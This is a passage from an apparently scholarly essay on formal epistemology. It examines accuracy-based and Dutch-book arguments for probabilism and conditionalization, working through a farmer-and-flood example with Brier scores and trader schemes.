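A measure is strictly proper if every agent whose credences obey the probability rules expects its own credences to score better than any others. Take an agent with credence p in a claim that is considering credence x instead. By the squared distance, it expects a score of

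p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Since the last term does not depend on x, the expected score is lowest when x equals p.

The plain distance from the truth is not strictly proper. By that measure, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain expects a score of 0.48 if it keeps that credence, but 0.40 if it moves to 1. It would have a reason to become certain of rain without learning anything. The argument against credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain also fails, because they get a total score of 1 whether or not it rains, the same as 0.5 and 0.5.

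Small changes to the Brier score can undo the theorem. Norton (2016) shows in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that it fails for three or more outcomes if we raise the distances to the power 1.99 or 2.01 instead of 2. Suppose that 28 horses run a race and one will win. If we use the fourth power, a credence of 1/4 in each horse scores about 0.42 whichever horse wins, while a credence of 1/28 in each scores about 0.86. Lower scores mean greater accuracy, so the credences of 1/4 are certain to be more accurate, although they add up to 7 rather than 1.

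Many measures besides the Brier score are strictly proper, but in each of them the score for false claims determines the score for true ones, apart from a constant. For example, if credence x in a false claim scores x³, credence x in a true claim must score x³ − 1.5x² plus a constant. If it scored the simpler (1 − x)³ instead, the measure would not be strictly proper.

### Whether strict propriety is more obvious than the rules

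Norton concludes that the accuracy argument is circular, because its supporters choose a measure of accuracy that already favours probabilities. Joyce offered an independent reason for this choice in 2009. He argued that, for any credences that obey the probability rules, some possible evidence would make them the only rational ones to have. Someone who knows that a die is fair, for example, should have credence 1/6 in each face. If, by some measure, this person expected other credences to be at least as accurate, they could rationally switch to them, so that measure must be wrong.

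Campbell-Moore and Levinstein argue in *Strict Propriety is Weak* that the main case for strict propriety supports only a weaker condition, under which agents never expect other credences to score better than their own but may expect them to score equally well. A useless measure that gave all credences the same score would meet this condition. Pruss (2022) also finds the weaker condition plausible and the strict one harder to defend, but accuracy arguments for probabilism need the strict one.

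Campbell-Moore and Levinstein close the gap with two further assumptions. The first is that moving a credence closer to the truth always improves its score, which is hard to deny and rules out the useless measure. The second is that the total score is the sum of the scores for individual claims. Norton questions this. Under a sum, five errors of 0.1 are exactly as bad as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46, and someone who cares about accuracy might disagree.

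Joyce's reason for not ruling out probabilities in advance also gives them a special status, because it does not extend to other credences. A defender can reply that the premise, that probabilistic credences are sometimes right, is much weaker than the conclusion that they are always required. That seems a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but it also shows how much the argument depends on examples such as dice. Many critics of probabilism accept it for dice but think that ignorance is different. In the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief, an agent with no evidence about which outcome will occur can give 0 to each, meaning only that nothing supports it yet. Such an agent has no reason to accept that giving 0 to a true claim should earn the worst possible score, so it can reject the measure before the question of strict propriety arises.

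Levinstein supports strict propriety in another way, by evaluating credences according to how well they serve an agent across many practical decisions. This gives the condition a basis other than intuition, but the accuracy argument then depends on a link between credences and choices, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 breaks a rule that is more obvious than strict propriety. Most people can see the problem with those credences immediately, but few have any opinion about expected scores. The argument is more useful to someone who accepts the probability rules in games of chance but is unsure about them elsewhere, provided they also accept that the same measure of accuracy should apply to both.

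### Cox's theorem and the route from preferences

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the probability rules without using bets or scores. He represented degrees of belief as real numbers and assumed that the degree for a claim determines the degree for its denial, and that the degree for "A and B" depends only on the degree for A and the degree for B given A. Given some technical conditions, the degrees then obey the probability rules after a suitable change of scale. Someone who follows Dempster and Shafer would reject the assumption about denials, because when a claim has degree 0, its denial can have degree 0 if there is no evidence, or degree 1 if the claim is known to be false.

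The change of scale also limits what the theorem can show. An agent that gives 0.6 to a claim and always gives 0.6 to its negation too, with its other degrees set to match, could satisfy all of Cox's assumptions, because its 0.6 would be another way of writing 0.5.

Ramsey and Savage instead derived credences from preferences, but they assumed axioms strong enough to imply expected utility maximization. So their methods don't apply to people who make the Allais choices, even though these people clearly have opinions about what is likely. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) proves a representation theorem that does apply to them. It uses Savage's idea that someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows considers rain more likely.

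Neth requires these comparisons to be complete and transitive and not to depend on the prizes. A certain prize must be at least as good as a chance of it. If an agent prefers betting on X to betting on Y, it must keep that preference when we add the same further way of winning to both bets. If the agent also distinguishes finely enough between events, exactly one probability function fits its comparisons. We can find its credence in rain by dividing the possibilities into ten equally likely parts. If rain is at least as likely as three of them together but less likely than four, the credence is at least 0.3 and less than 0.4. Finer divisions narrow the range.

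An agent can satisfy these axioms while violating Independence, having preferential gaps between prizes, or even choosing lotteries with worse chances throughout. But Neth aims to measure credences and does not argue that rationality requires them to obey the probability rules. The axiom about adding a further way of winning is additivity stated in terms of preferences. People violate it in Ellsberg's urn example when adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference. The theorem shows that probabilism does not depend on expected utility, but it gives someone who doubts additivity no new reason to accept additivity.

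An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would presumably be indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it doesn't. If its other preferences satisfy the axioms, Neth's method assigns it credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Neth suggests that the comparisons may be psychologically real and the numbers only a way of representing them. On that view, the agent's 0.6s are not a mistake unless they make some further difference, such as leading the agent to pay 60 cents for each ticket.

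## Updating by conditionalization: the betting argument

The probability rules apply to an agent's credences at one time, so they don't specify how those credences should change when the agent learns something. Conditionalization is the usual rule for such changes. It uses probability theory's formula for conditional credence, but that formula alone does not require an agent to change any of its credences.

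An agent's credence in H given E is its credence in both together, divided by its credence in E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose that this evening a farmer has credence 0.5 that a storm will arrive overnight (E). Her credence that the river will flood tomorrow (H) is 0.6 given a storm and 0.2 given no storm, so her overall credence in a flood is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If she learns in the morning only that the storm has arrived, conditionalization requires her to raise her credence in a flood from 0.4 to 0.6, her evening credence in a flood given a storm.

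Suppose she becomes certain of the storm but leaves her credence in a flood at 0.4. Her credences can still obey the probability rules at each time, but her credence in a flood given a storm has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. Conditionalization forbids this change because it requires an agent who learns E to keep all her credences given E the same.

In easy cases this seems too obvious to need an argument. Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number should raise their credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3, since they have learned nothing about which even number it was. But the rule is just as strict with a farmer who lies awake and realises that she had overestimated how fast the river rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers find this too rigid, and that Richard Jeffrey, who extended conditionalization to uncertain evidence, did not treat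 it as a strict requirement. (The formula also gives no answer if the agent had credence 0 in what it learns, though Michael Rescorla has extended the rule and the betting argument to such cases.)

### A loss in two stages

The standard argument comes from David Lewis's *Why conditionalize?*, which he wrote in 1972 as a course handout. Lewis thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 with Lewis's permission.

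Suppose the farmer plans to stay at 0.4 if the storm arrives, and a trader knows this. In the evening the trader sells her three bets:

- For 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if there is a storm and a flood.
- For 30 cents, a bet that pays 60 cents if there is no storm.
- For 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if there is a storm.

Each price is fair by her evening credences. The first two bets together cost 60 cents and amount to a conditional bet on a flood, refunded if there is no storm. The third is a side bet of 10 cents on the storm at even odds. If the storm arrives, the trader offers her 40 cents for the bet on a flood. By then she considers that a fair price, so she sells.

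| Cents gained or lost | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional bet | −60 | −60 |
| Gets her money back | 0 | +60 |
| Sells the bet on a flood | +40 | 0 |
| Side bet on the storm | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

She loses 10 cents whether or not the storm arrives, and the flood makes no difference. Without the side bet she would lose 20 cents in a storm and nothing otherwise, so the side bet spreads the loss over both cases. If she planned to raise her credence above 0.6, the trader would take the opposite side of every bet. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that an agent who conditionalizes avoids such losses.

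### What the trader needs to know

The trader can guarantee a profit only by knowing in advance what the farmer will do, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989. If she might end up at either 0.4 or 0.8 after a storm, a trader who has sold her the conditional bet for 60 cents risks having to pay 80 cents to buy it back. It would be enough for the farmer to have a definite credence that she will end up at 0.4, because the trader could add another side bet that wins if she does something else. But the argument doesn't show that she must have such a credence, or any plan at all. It counts against planning to violate conditionalization, but not against a farmer who makes no plan and finds herself at 0.4 in the morning, or who plans to move to 0.6 and then doesn't.

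Skyrms (1993) accepts that the argument is about plans. On his account, coherence here is a property of a strategy for revising opinions, so people who consider only the credences on two different days will understandably doubt that there is anything to criticise.

QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which quantum states express an agent's degrees of belief about its own future experiences. In *Extending the Agent in QBism*, Pienaar (2020) accepts the Dutch book argument for the probability rules but holds that an agent can break the updating rule without exposing itself to a Dutch book. That is true of an agent with no plan, but not of the farmer. Pienaar proposes that the updating rule rests instead on "World-coherence", which means fitting one's beliefs to regularities one has found in experience. Galileo's law of falling bodies constrains beliefs in the same way, and an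 astronaut in orbit would have no reason to follow it. The authority of conditionalization would then depend on what the world is like. But it is hard to see how experience could teach an agent this rule, since the agent already needs some way of updating to learn from experience.

The argument also assumes that the propositions the farmer might learn form an evidence partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true and she will learn that one. Here the two propositions are that the storm has arrived and that it has not. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that without a partition, agents that conditionalize can face a sure loss too. Suppose someone will roll a fair die and tell an agent either that the number is at most 4 or that it is at least 3. The agent's credence in "3 or 4" is 1/3 beforehand, and conditionalizing on either statement raises it to 1/2. A trader can therefore give the agent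 $2 for a ticket that pays $6 on a 3 or a 4, and later sell it back for $3.

The agent could avoid this loss by conditionalizing on the fact that it heard one statement rather than the other. If the speaker picks at random when both statements are true, that fact leaves its credence at 1/3. Lewis seems to have assumed that ideal agents always learn from a partition. If an agent does not, we cannot tell from a sure loss whether it follows the rule.

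As with money pumps, the trader must not rely on information that the farmer lacks. The scheme meets this condition because both know her plan in the evening, and both know in the morning whether the storm has arrived.

### Two people who disagree

David Christensen objected in 1991 that a trader can exploit two people in the same way. He imagines that his credence in rain is 0.25 and his wife's is 0.5. A trader offers him a bet that wins $1 if it stays dry and loses $3 if it rains, and offers her a bet that wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it stays dry. Each considers their own bet fair, but together they lose $1 whatever the weather. Yet the two can disagree about the weather without either being irrational. The farmer's loss also comes from combining bets based on two different sets of credences, so if the couple's loss doesn't show irrationality, it is unclear why the farmer's should.

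Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2013 that a couple with a joint bank account would be irrational to keep losing money like this when they could talk to each other. Easwaran and Stern build a general account on this reply in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. On their view, credences should fit together when the people or "time slices" (a person as they are at one moment) that have them share a goal and can coordinate. Before the couple start shopping, their opinions about rain affect nothing they are doing together, so they can reasonably differ. But if they are buying dinner and one gets strawberries for a picnic while the other gets a roast to eat by the fire, they have wasted money by their own standards.

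The shared aim and the ability to coordinate both matter. Two politicians who want to help the same party should coordinate their opinions about the stock market if their decisions depend on it. One of them and a rich donor may also share an aim, but if the law forbids them to discuss strategy, any conflicting gambles they make are unfortunate rather than irrational.

A person's time slices usually meet both conditions, because people pursue long projects and remember what they thought. But Saul, whose values change on the road to Damascus, may see his earlier self as a competitor, and someone who drank too much last night may be unable to use what they learned then. Easwaran and Stern therefore agree with Christensen that conditionalization is not a universal requirement, although they think it binds most people most of the time.

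One might object that the couple need only a shared plan, not shared credences. They could agree on pasta, which suits any weather, and still disagree about rain. Easwaran and Stern answer that people who plan together don't know what choices each of them will face. They need to agree in advance how large a possible gain would justify a given risk, and that amounts to agreeing on a credence. This is convincing for people with many unpredictable decisions ahead, but less so for a couple buying one dinner. It is more convincing for the farmer, who can expect many decisions that depend on the river.

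Skyrms's point about strategies suggests another reply. The farmer has a plan for what she will think tomorrow, while the husband has no plan for what his wife will think. The farmer holds her evening credences and her plan at the same time, so a conflict between them might be a fault in her that the husband does not have. This reply works only if she has adopted the plan and not merely predicted her later opinion, because a husband who could predict his wife's opinions perfectly would be no more at fault than one who could not.

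### Deciding one bet at a time

Isaac Levi (2002), in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, rejects betting arguments for conditionalization and money-pump arguments against cyclic preferences. According to Rabinowicz, Levi thinks arguments from sure loss are fully valid when all the choices occur at one time and invalid when they are spread over time.

One reason to distrust the scheme against the farmer is that she can look ahead. She knows in the evening that if the storm arrives, she will sell for 40 cents a bet that she now thinks would be worth 60. She should therefore refuse to pay 60 cents for the conditional bet, so the scheme fails at the first step, just as the standard money pump fails against a coffee drinker who looks ahead.

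But the trader can change the scheme, as in the pumps for Independence. Suppose the farmer already owns a ticket that pays $1 if there is a storm and a flood. The trader offers to go away for 5 cents. If she refuses and the storm arrives, he will come back and offer her 45 cents for the ticket. She knows she would accept, because the ticket would then be worth only 40 cents to her. Her evening credences give that sale a 0.5 chance of losing her 15 cents, an average loss of 7.5 cents, so she pays the 5 cents. Yet she could have kept both the ticket and the 5 cents by refusing both offers.

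Rabinowicz questions Levi's position in *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books*. He treats Dutch books, like money pumps, as conditional advice for agents that make decisions one by one, whether the choices arise together or over time. Considering bets together is fairly easy when they are all on offer at once, but can be demanding when some lie in the future.

If that is right, the practical advice is stronger for conditionalization than for the probability rules, which is nearly the opposite of Levi's view. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can avoid a loss by looking at both tickets before it buys either. The farmer would have to decide in the evening what she will do in the morning, and then keep to that decision when she no longer agrees with it. Even so, conditionalization would have authority only for agents that cannot easily plan all their choices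 together.

### Trusting one's later opinions

The farmer is also open to exploitation if she merely expects to stay at 0.4, without having planned it. Van Fraassen showed this in 1984, in an argument for a principle that he called Reflection. If P is an agent's current credence function and Pₜ is the one it will have at a later time t, then

P(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x.

Reflection requires, roughly, that an agent defer to the opinion it will later have. Suppose the farmer expects to have credence 0.4 in a flood if the storm arrives and 0.2 if it does not. Since she will have credence 0.4 only if the storm arrives, Reflection requires her current credence in a flood given a storm to be 0.4, but it is 0.6.

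In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen stops relying on bets and defends a more general version, under which an agent's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may later have. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although the forecaster's own procedures will lower it to below 20% by morning whatever data arrive overnight. We can see that these procedures are defective without considering any bets.

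Staying within the range is not always enough to avoid a sure loss. The farmer's credence of 0.4 in a flood falls within her expected range of 0.2 to 0.4. Hellman and Pintér (2024) prove in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* that when there are finitely many possibilities, an agent avoids exploitation only if its current credences are a weighted average of the complete sets of credences it may later have. To get 0.4 as an average of 0.4 and 0.2, the farmer would have to give all the weight to 0.4, and so be certain of the storm. Van Fraassen recovers the exact formula by applying his range principle to expected values as well as credences.

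An agent that is sure it will conditionalize on one member of a partition satisfies Reflection. Its possible later credences in a flood are 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. Van Fraassen finds it remarkable that critics of Reflection had not raised the same objections to conditionalization, since conditionalization implies Reflection. He denies that rationality requires conditionalization and offers Reflection as a weaker constraint.

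Yet in some cases Reflection is clearly bad advice. William Talbott describes a person who had spaghetti last night and has credence 0.99 that she did. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so she expects that in a year, having forgotten last night's dinner, she will have credence 0.1 that it was spaghetti. Expecting to forget gives her no reason to lower her credence now. In Christensen's example, someone has just taken a drug that will soon make him believe he can fly but will leave his other faculties intact. He should not treat that future belief as evidence that he will be able to fly.

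A trader can exploit both the diner and the drug-taker. The diner would pay 99 cents today for a ticket that pays $1 if she had spaghetti last night, and would sell it for 10 cents in a year. The drug-taker would now accept almost nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly, and would later buy it back for nearly $1. Since neither has made a mistake, exposure to a sure loss over time does not by itself show that an agent is irrational.

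Van Fraassen replies that the diner should plan to have no definite opinion a year later about one particular dinner, only about how often she ate spaghetti at the time. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it is compatible with her current 0.99. Beliefs caused by drugs or hypnosis may not count as her own opinions, just as Reflection does not apply to a time when she will be dead. In less extreme cases, she should commit herself to changing her mind only for good reasons. The advice about vagueness is sensible, but it would be strange to call the diner incoherent if she expected to follow the frequencies instead. And the drug in Christensen's example changes only one belief, so it is hard to deny that the belief is really his. Jeffrey and others would restrict Reflection to changes that the agent considers reasonable, and Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of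 the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as being about learning and other favourable changes.

Other philosophers have tried to keep the betting argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection. Christopher Hitchcock suggests that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the trader can make it without knowing anything the agent doesn't. This might excuse the diner, since a trader may have to exploit what she has forgotten, but not the drug-taker, who remembers everything. R. A. Briggs observes that the bets against someone who violates conditionalization lose money in every possible world, whereas the bets against someone who violates Reflection don't lose money in some worlds where that person's beliefs are different. Briggs concludes that the first kind of loss reveals incoherence and the second only self-doubt. Anna Mahtani objects that this test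 also classes as incoherent some people who merely doubt themselves. Her own test leaves open whether there is a sound betting argument for conditionalization.

The difference between planning and predicting seems to me more useful. The diner predicts a credence of 0.1, but she doesn't endorse it and would probably keep the memory if she could do so without giving anything up. A farmer who plans to stay at 0.4 is choosing a credence that she already considers wrong for the circumstances in which she will have it. We can criticise her for that in the evening, before she has learned or traded anything. We can also criticise such plans directly, without using bets, by arguing from expected accuracy. The betting argument then supports a synchronic requirement that an agent's plans fit its current credences, but leaves open whether the agent must later carry out those plans.

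### Whether any requirement spans times

According to time-slice rationality, the farmer's credence in the morning should fit the evidence she has then, including what she remembers, and her evening credences have no authority over it. This gives the right result for the diner, whose only evidence a year from now will be how often she ate spaghetti. It can also explain why conditionalization usually seems right, since people tend to keep their old evidence and add to it. If the farmer's evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in a flood given a storm, and she learns only that the storm has arrived, she will reach 0.6 by following her evidence, without consulting her earlier opinion.

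The view has more trouble with an agent whose credence in a flood swings between 0.3 and 0.7 every minute while its evidence stays the same. If the evidence supports only one credence, the agent is misjudging its evidence at least half the time, and a time-slice theorist can criticise it for that. But many philosophers think the same evidence can permit several credences. If 0.3 and 0.7 are both permissible, the agent is rational at every moment, even though it would keep starting a flood wall and then abandoning it.

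Easwaran and Stern can criticise this agent, because its time slices share a project and can coordinate. But their account gives no special status to a single moment either. They describe a man who believes that the main street of his town runs roughly east to west, that the railway runs roughly north to south, and that the two are roughly parallel. He uses his beliefs about the street to get around town and his beliefs about the railway to reach distant cities, so the inconsistency causes him no practical problems. They suggest that he may be under no rational pressure to remove it. Anyone who thinks he is plainly irrational has reason to doubt that shared goals and coordination explain why credences at one time should fit together, and therefore that they fully explain conditionalization.

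## Updating by conditionalization: the accuracy arguments

The farmer's plan to keep her credence in a flood at 0.4 after a storm is flawed even if nobody wants to bet with her. Her evening credence in a flood given a storm is 0.6, so she should expect the plan to leave her credence further from the truth than necessary. The accuracy arguments for conditionalization develop this criticism.

### The plan an agent expects to be most accurate

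In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) consider an agent whose credences obey the probability rules and who will soon learn which member of an evidence partition is true. A plan specifies the credences the agent will adopt after each possible piece of evidence. The plan's expected inaccuracy is the average inaccuracy of the credences the agent would end up with in each possible case, weighted by its present credences. Greaves and Wallace proved that the plan to conditionalize has the lowest expected inaccuracy if the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper, meaning that any agent with probabilistic credences expects its own credences to be less inaccurate than any others.

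The proof starts by sorting the possible cases according to what the agent would learn in them. The expected inaccuracy of a plan is then a sum with one term for each piece of evidence E:

P(E) × (expected inaccuracy, calculated with P(· | E), of the credences planned for E).

The agent can choose its credences for each E separately, so the best plan makes every term as small as possible. Since P(· | E) obeys the probability rules, strict propriety guarantees that the term for E is smallest when the planned credences are P(· | E), so the best plan is to conditionalize.

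We can check this for the farmer by applying the Brier score to her credence in a flood. If she stays at 0.4 after a storm, her expected score given a storm is 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28. If she moves to 0.6, it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is lower and therefore better. Suppose that under either plan she would move to 0.2 after a night without a storm, which gives an expected score of 0.16. Since she thinks a storm is as likely as not, her plan to stay at 0.4 after a storm has an overall expected score of 0.22, against 0.20 for conditionalizing.

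The comparison leaves out plans such as being certain of a flood whenever one is coming. That plan would be perfectly accurate, but the farmer couldn't follow it, because it requires different responses in cases where she has learned the same thing.

This proof depends on strict propriety, so anyone who doubted that condition in the argument for the probability rules can raise the same doubts here. A practical argument that Peter Brown published in 1976 requires neither strict propriety nor a trader who knows the farmer's plans. Suppose that sandbagging her barn would cost the farmer $500 and save her $1,000 in a flood. After a storm, she will do it if her credence in a flood is 0.6, since she then expects to save $600, but not if it is 0.4. In the evening she already thinks that sandbagging would be worthwhile after a storm, so she expects a plan to adopt 0.4 to leave her $100 worse off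 if one arrives. Brown showed that an agent never expects another plan to lead to better decisions than conditionalizing, and that for every other plan there are some decisions in which the agent expects it to do worse.

### From unreasonable to inconsistent

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, think that these arguments show too little. Choosing an option with a low expected value may be unreasonable, but it isn't inconsistent, and a lottery ticket sometimes wins. The farmer's plan could also turn out well, because if the storm arrives and the river doesn't flood, a credence of 0.4 will be closer to the truth than 0.6.

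The result also applies only to agents that already have probabilistic credences, and it assumes that they should minimize expected inaccuracy. That assumption applies expected utility theory to accuracy, so someone who accepts Buchak's account of risk rejects it. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore look for an argument that relies on dominance, as Joyce's argument for the probability rules does.

They score the agent's present credences and its plan together. The inaccuracy of the pair in a given case is the inaccuracy of the present credences plus the inaccuracy of the credences that the agent would adopt in that case. (A weighted sum would also work, for an agent that cares less about its later accuracy.) Their theorem places the same conditions on the measure as the theorem for the probability rules, and makes three claims:

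- If any of the present or planned credences break the probability rules, the pair is dominated by one that obeys them and conditionalizes.
- If the plan is not to conditionalize, some pair that obeys the rules and conditionalizes is more accurate in every possible case.
- If a pair obeys the rules and conditionalizes, no other pair dominates it.

To see how this works, take just three of the farmer's credences. In the evening she has credence 0.3 that there will be a storm and a flood, and 0.2 that there will be a storm without a flood. After a storm she plans to have credence 0.4 in a flood. Compare her with someone who has 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and is otherwise just like her:

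| Credences | Storm and flood | Storm, no flood | No storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, then 0.4 | 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.89 | 0.09 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.89 | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 |
| 0.25, 0.25, then 0.5 | 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.875 | 0.0625 + 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.875 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The other person has a lower total, and so is more accurate, whatever happens. If we counted more of the farmer's credences, a different pair might beat hers, but the theorem guarantees that some pair would.

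However, the better pair changes her evening credences as well as her plan. If she kept her evening credences and planned to move to 0.6, her total would fall to 0.69 in a storm with a flood but rise to 1.09 in a storm without one. So the dominance argument shows that her credences and plan don't match, but not which one she should change. Pettigrew and Briggs accept this. On their reading, conditionalization requires an agent's credences and plan to match, but doesn't determine what an agent with particular credences should plan. A farmer whose evidence supports 0.6 should presumably change the plan, but we need expected accuracy or a judgement about her evidence to reach that conclusion.

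A sceptic can also refuse to add up accuracy at different times. Pettigrew and Briggs answer that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime than less, but admit that they don't know how to settle the matter with someone who cares only about accuracy at each moment.

### Evidence the agent had ruled out

Nielsen found that the last claim in the theorem is false. The counterexample has three possible worlds, say a ball being red, white or blue. An agent has credence 0 in red and 1/2 in each of the other colours, and will learn whether the ball is red. It plans to keep its credences if it learns that the ball isn't red, and to become certain that the ball is white if it learns that the ball is red.

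This plan is absurd, but it counts as conditionalizing under the definition that Pettigrew and Briggs use, which requires that, for every A,

P(A and E) = P(E) × (planned credence in A after learning E).

When P(E) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever the agent plans. Yet if the ball is red, a plan to become certain of red on learning this would have a Brier score of 0 over the eight propositions about the ball's colour, while the absurd plan would have a score of 4. The two plans would do equally well in the other two cases, so the first dominates the absurd plan.

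Nielsen repairs the theorem using plans that give credence 1 to whatever the agent learns, which he calls "Blackwell" plans after the statistician David Blackwell. If a pair obeys the probability rules, conditionalizes and has a Blackwell plan, no other pair dominates it. If it obeys the rules and conditionalizes but lacks a Blackwell plan, a pair with all three features dominates it, though no pair is more accurate than it in every case.

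The correction matters because Pettigrew and Briggs condemn a pair only if another is more accurate in every case and is not itself dominated. The original theorem was false, so nothing guaranteed that such an alternative existed. Nielsen shows that one exists whenever the plan departs from conditionalization or the agent's present credences break the probability rules, so the same argument supports both requirements. The argument still doesn't forbid the absurd plan for the red ball, because that plan is no worse than its rival if the ball is white or blue. To forbid it, we would have to say that agents should avoid every dominated pair, and Nielsen leaves open whether we should.

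### Learning something and learning that one has learned it

In their proof, Greaves and Wallace sort cases by which piece of evidence is true, but an agent follows its plan according to what it learns. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) points out that these are equivalent only if the agent is certain that it will learn each possible piece of evidence exactly when that evidence is true.

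Rational people often lack this certainty. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but she knows that it could be raining there without the radio mentioning it. The same problem arises if we say that she would learn only that the radio is reporting rain, because it might be reporting rain while she hears only static. If we say instead that she learns only about her own experience, we have to assume that she notices everything about it that she might have learned, including the reporter's accent.

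Schoenfield therefore sorts cases by what the agent learns. These cases always form a partition, because exactly one proposition is the strongest that the agent learns. The same proof shows that, on learning E, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on having learned E. In the die example, an agent hears either "at most 4" or "at least 3" from a speaker who picks at random when both are true. If the agent conditionalizes on the statement alone, its credence that the die landed on 3 or 4 rises to 1/2, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it conditionalizes on having heard the statement, its credence stays at 1/3, and its expected score is about 0.22.

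That seems the right advice about the die, but in general the revised rule has a controversial consequence. An agent that conditionalizes on having learned E becomes certain that it learned E. Many philosophers deny that we always know what we know, and they would reject this consequence too. Aaron Bronfman suggested comparing only plans the agent can carry out, which might exclude the revised rule for someone who can't always tell what they have learned. Schoenfield replies that this makes the right rule depend on each agent's limitations. Greaves and Wallace were describing an ideal processor of information, which can take whatever it has learned, put "I learned that" in front of it, and conditionalize on the result.

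*Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023) defends ordinary conditionalization for people who think we can be rationally unsure what our evidence is. Suppose you are about to open your eyes, with credence 0.9 that you will see your hand, 0.05 that a demon will deceive you into seeming to see one, and 0.05 that you will have no such experience. If you see your hand, you learn that you have one. If the demon deceives you, you learn only that you seem to see one, which doesn't tell you whether you are being deceived. Conditionalizing on that evidence gives you a credence of about 0.95 that you have a hand. Conditionalizing instead on the fact that this is all you learned would make you certain that a demon is deceiving you.

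You would be right, which is why the revised rule has a better expected score. But Zendejas Medina argues that rationality doesn't require you to carry out that plan, because you haven't learned that its condition holds. A poker player may plan to raise if she has the best cards. If she does have them but can't see the other players' cards, she isn't irrational for not raising. Similarly, the deceived person has learned that they seem to see a hand, but not that this is all they have learned. So they have to carry out the plan for seeming to see a hand. Judged across all the cases in which they seem to see one, the most accurate credences are those that ordinary conditionalization recommends.

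This reply keeps conditionalization while allowing an agent to be uncertain about its evidence, but it needs more premises. Zendejas Medina evaluates plans by their expected value and uses a version of Savage's sure-thing principle to combine plans for different circumstances. A reader who found Allais's choices reasonable may reject both. The reply is also consistent with Schoenfield's verdict on the die. In that case the agent knows which statement it heard, so that fact is part of its evidence, and both rules leave its credence at 1/3.

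### Evidence that may be false

Greaves and Wallace, like Pettigrew and Briggs, assume that whatever the agent learns is true. (Schoenfield's result doesn't need this assumption, but it supports conditionalizing on having learned E, not on E itself.) Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, objects that scientists routinely update on instrument readings, fossil dates and economic data, any of which could be wrong. Updating only on propositions about one's own experience might reduce the risk of error, but few sciences work that way. We therefore need a requirement for agents that become certain of something false.

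Rescorla adds that the agent's other credences must change because of the new certainty. Suppose someone has credence 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other colour. He then sees the vase in dim light and becomes certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. If he conditionalized on "blue or green", he would have credence 1/2 in each of those colours, which would ignore most of what he saw.

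In *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, Pettigrew (2020) extends the dominance argument to cover false certainties. The argument relies on the requirement that an agent's present credences be a weighted average of the complete sets of credences it might have later. If they aren't, we can replace the present credences and each possible set of later credences with alternatives that have a better total score. The total is better in every possible world and for every possible set of later credences, even when the agent has become certain of a falsehood.

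Conditionalization follows if the things the agent might become certain of exclude each other. In the morning, the farmer will be certain either that the storm has arrived or that it hasn't. Her evening credence in a storm is 0.5. Since she will have credence 1 in a storm in one case and 0 in the other, the weight on her credences after a storm must be 0.5. Her evening credence in a storm with a flood is 0.3, so

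0.3 = 0.5 × (her credence in a flood when she is certain of a storm).

That credence must therefore be 0.6. This follows even if no storm has arrived and she has mistaken a strong wind for one.

But the derivation assumes her certainty. Suppose she knows that on one night in five without a storm, the wind will convince her that there was one. She would then expect to be more accurate if she stayed slightly unsure about the storm and treated her impression as evidence of one. Pettigrew's requirement allows this, because it covers only how her other credences should change if she becomes certain, not whether the wind should make her certain.

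Pettigrew also has a doubt about the requirement. Suppose someone's evidence permits two sets of credences. In the evening, after a stressful day, she favours the more extreme set, but she knows that after a night's sleep she will favour the more moderate one. Both sets are rational, yet her evening credences are not an average of her possible morning credences, because the moderate set is the only possibility. Pettigrew has no firm view on whether she does anything wrong, so an argument that she does needs more than an intuition to support it. Pettigrew gives a betting argument for the requirement as well as the accuracy argument, but both rely on adding up results across the two times.

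### A bad plan and a good disposition

In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) accepts that conditionalizing is the right way to respond to evidence, but argues that planning to conditionalize is a mistake. In her examples, she is choosing a pet for her son. If the shop has a green lizard and a red salamander, and you learn that she chose the lizard, you should conclude that the pet is green. If the shop has one lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander, and you learn only that she chose a salamander, you should be about 0.5 confident that it is red and about 0.5 confident that it is spotted. Conditionalization gives the right answer in both cases.

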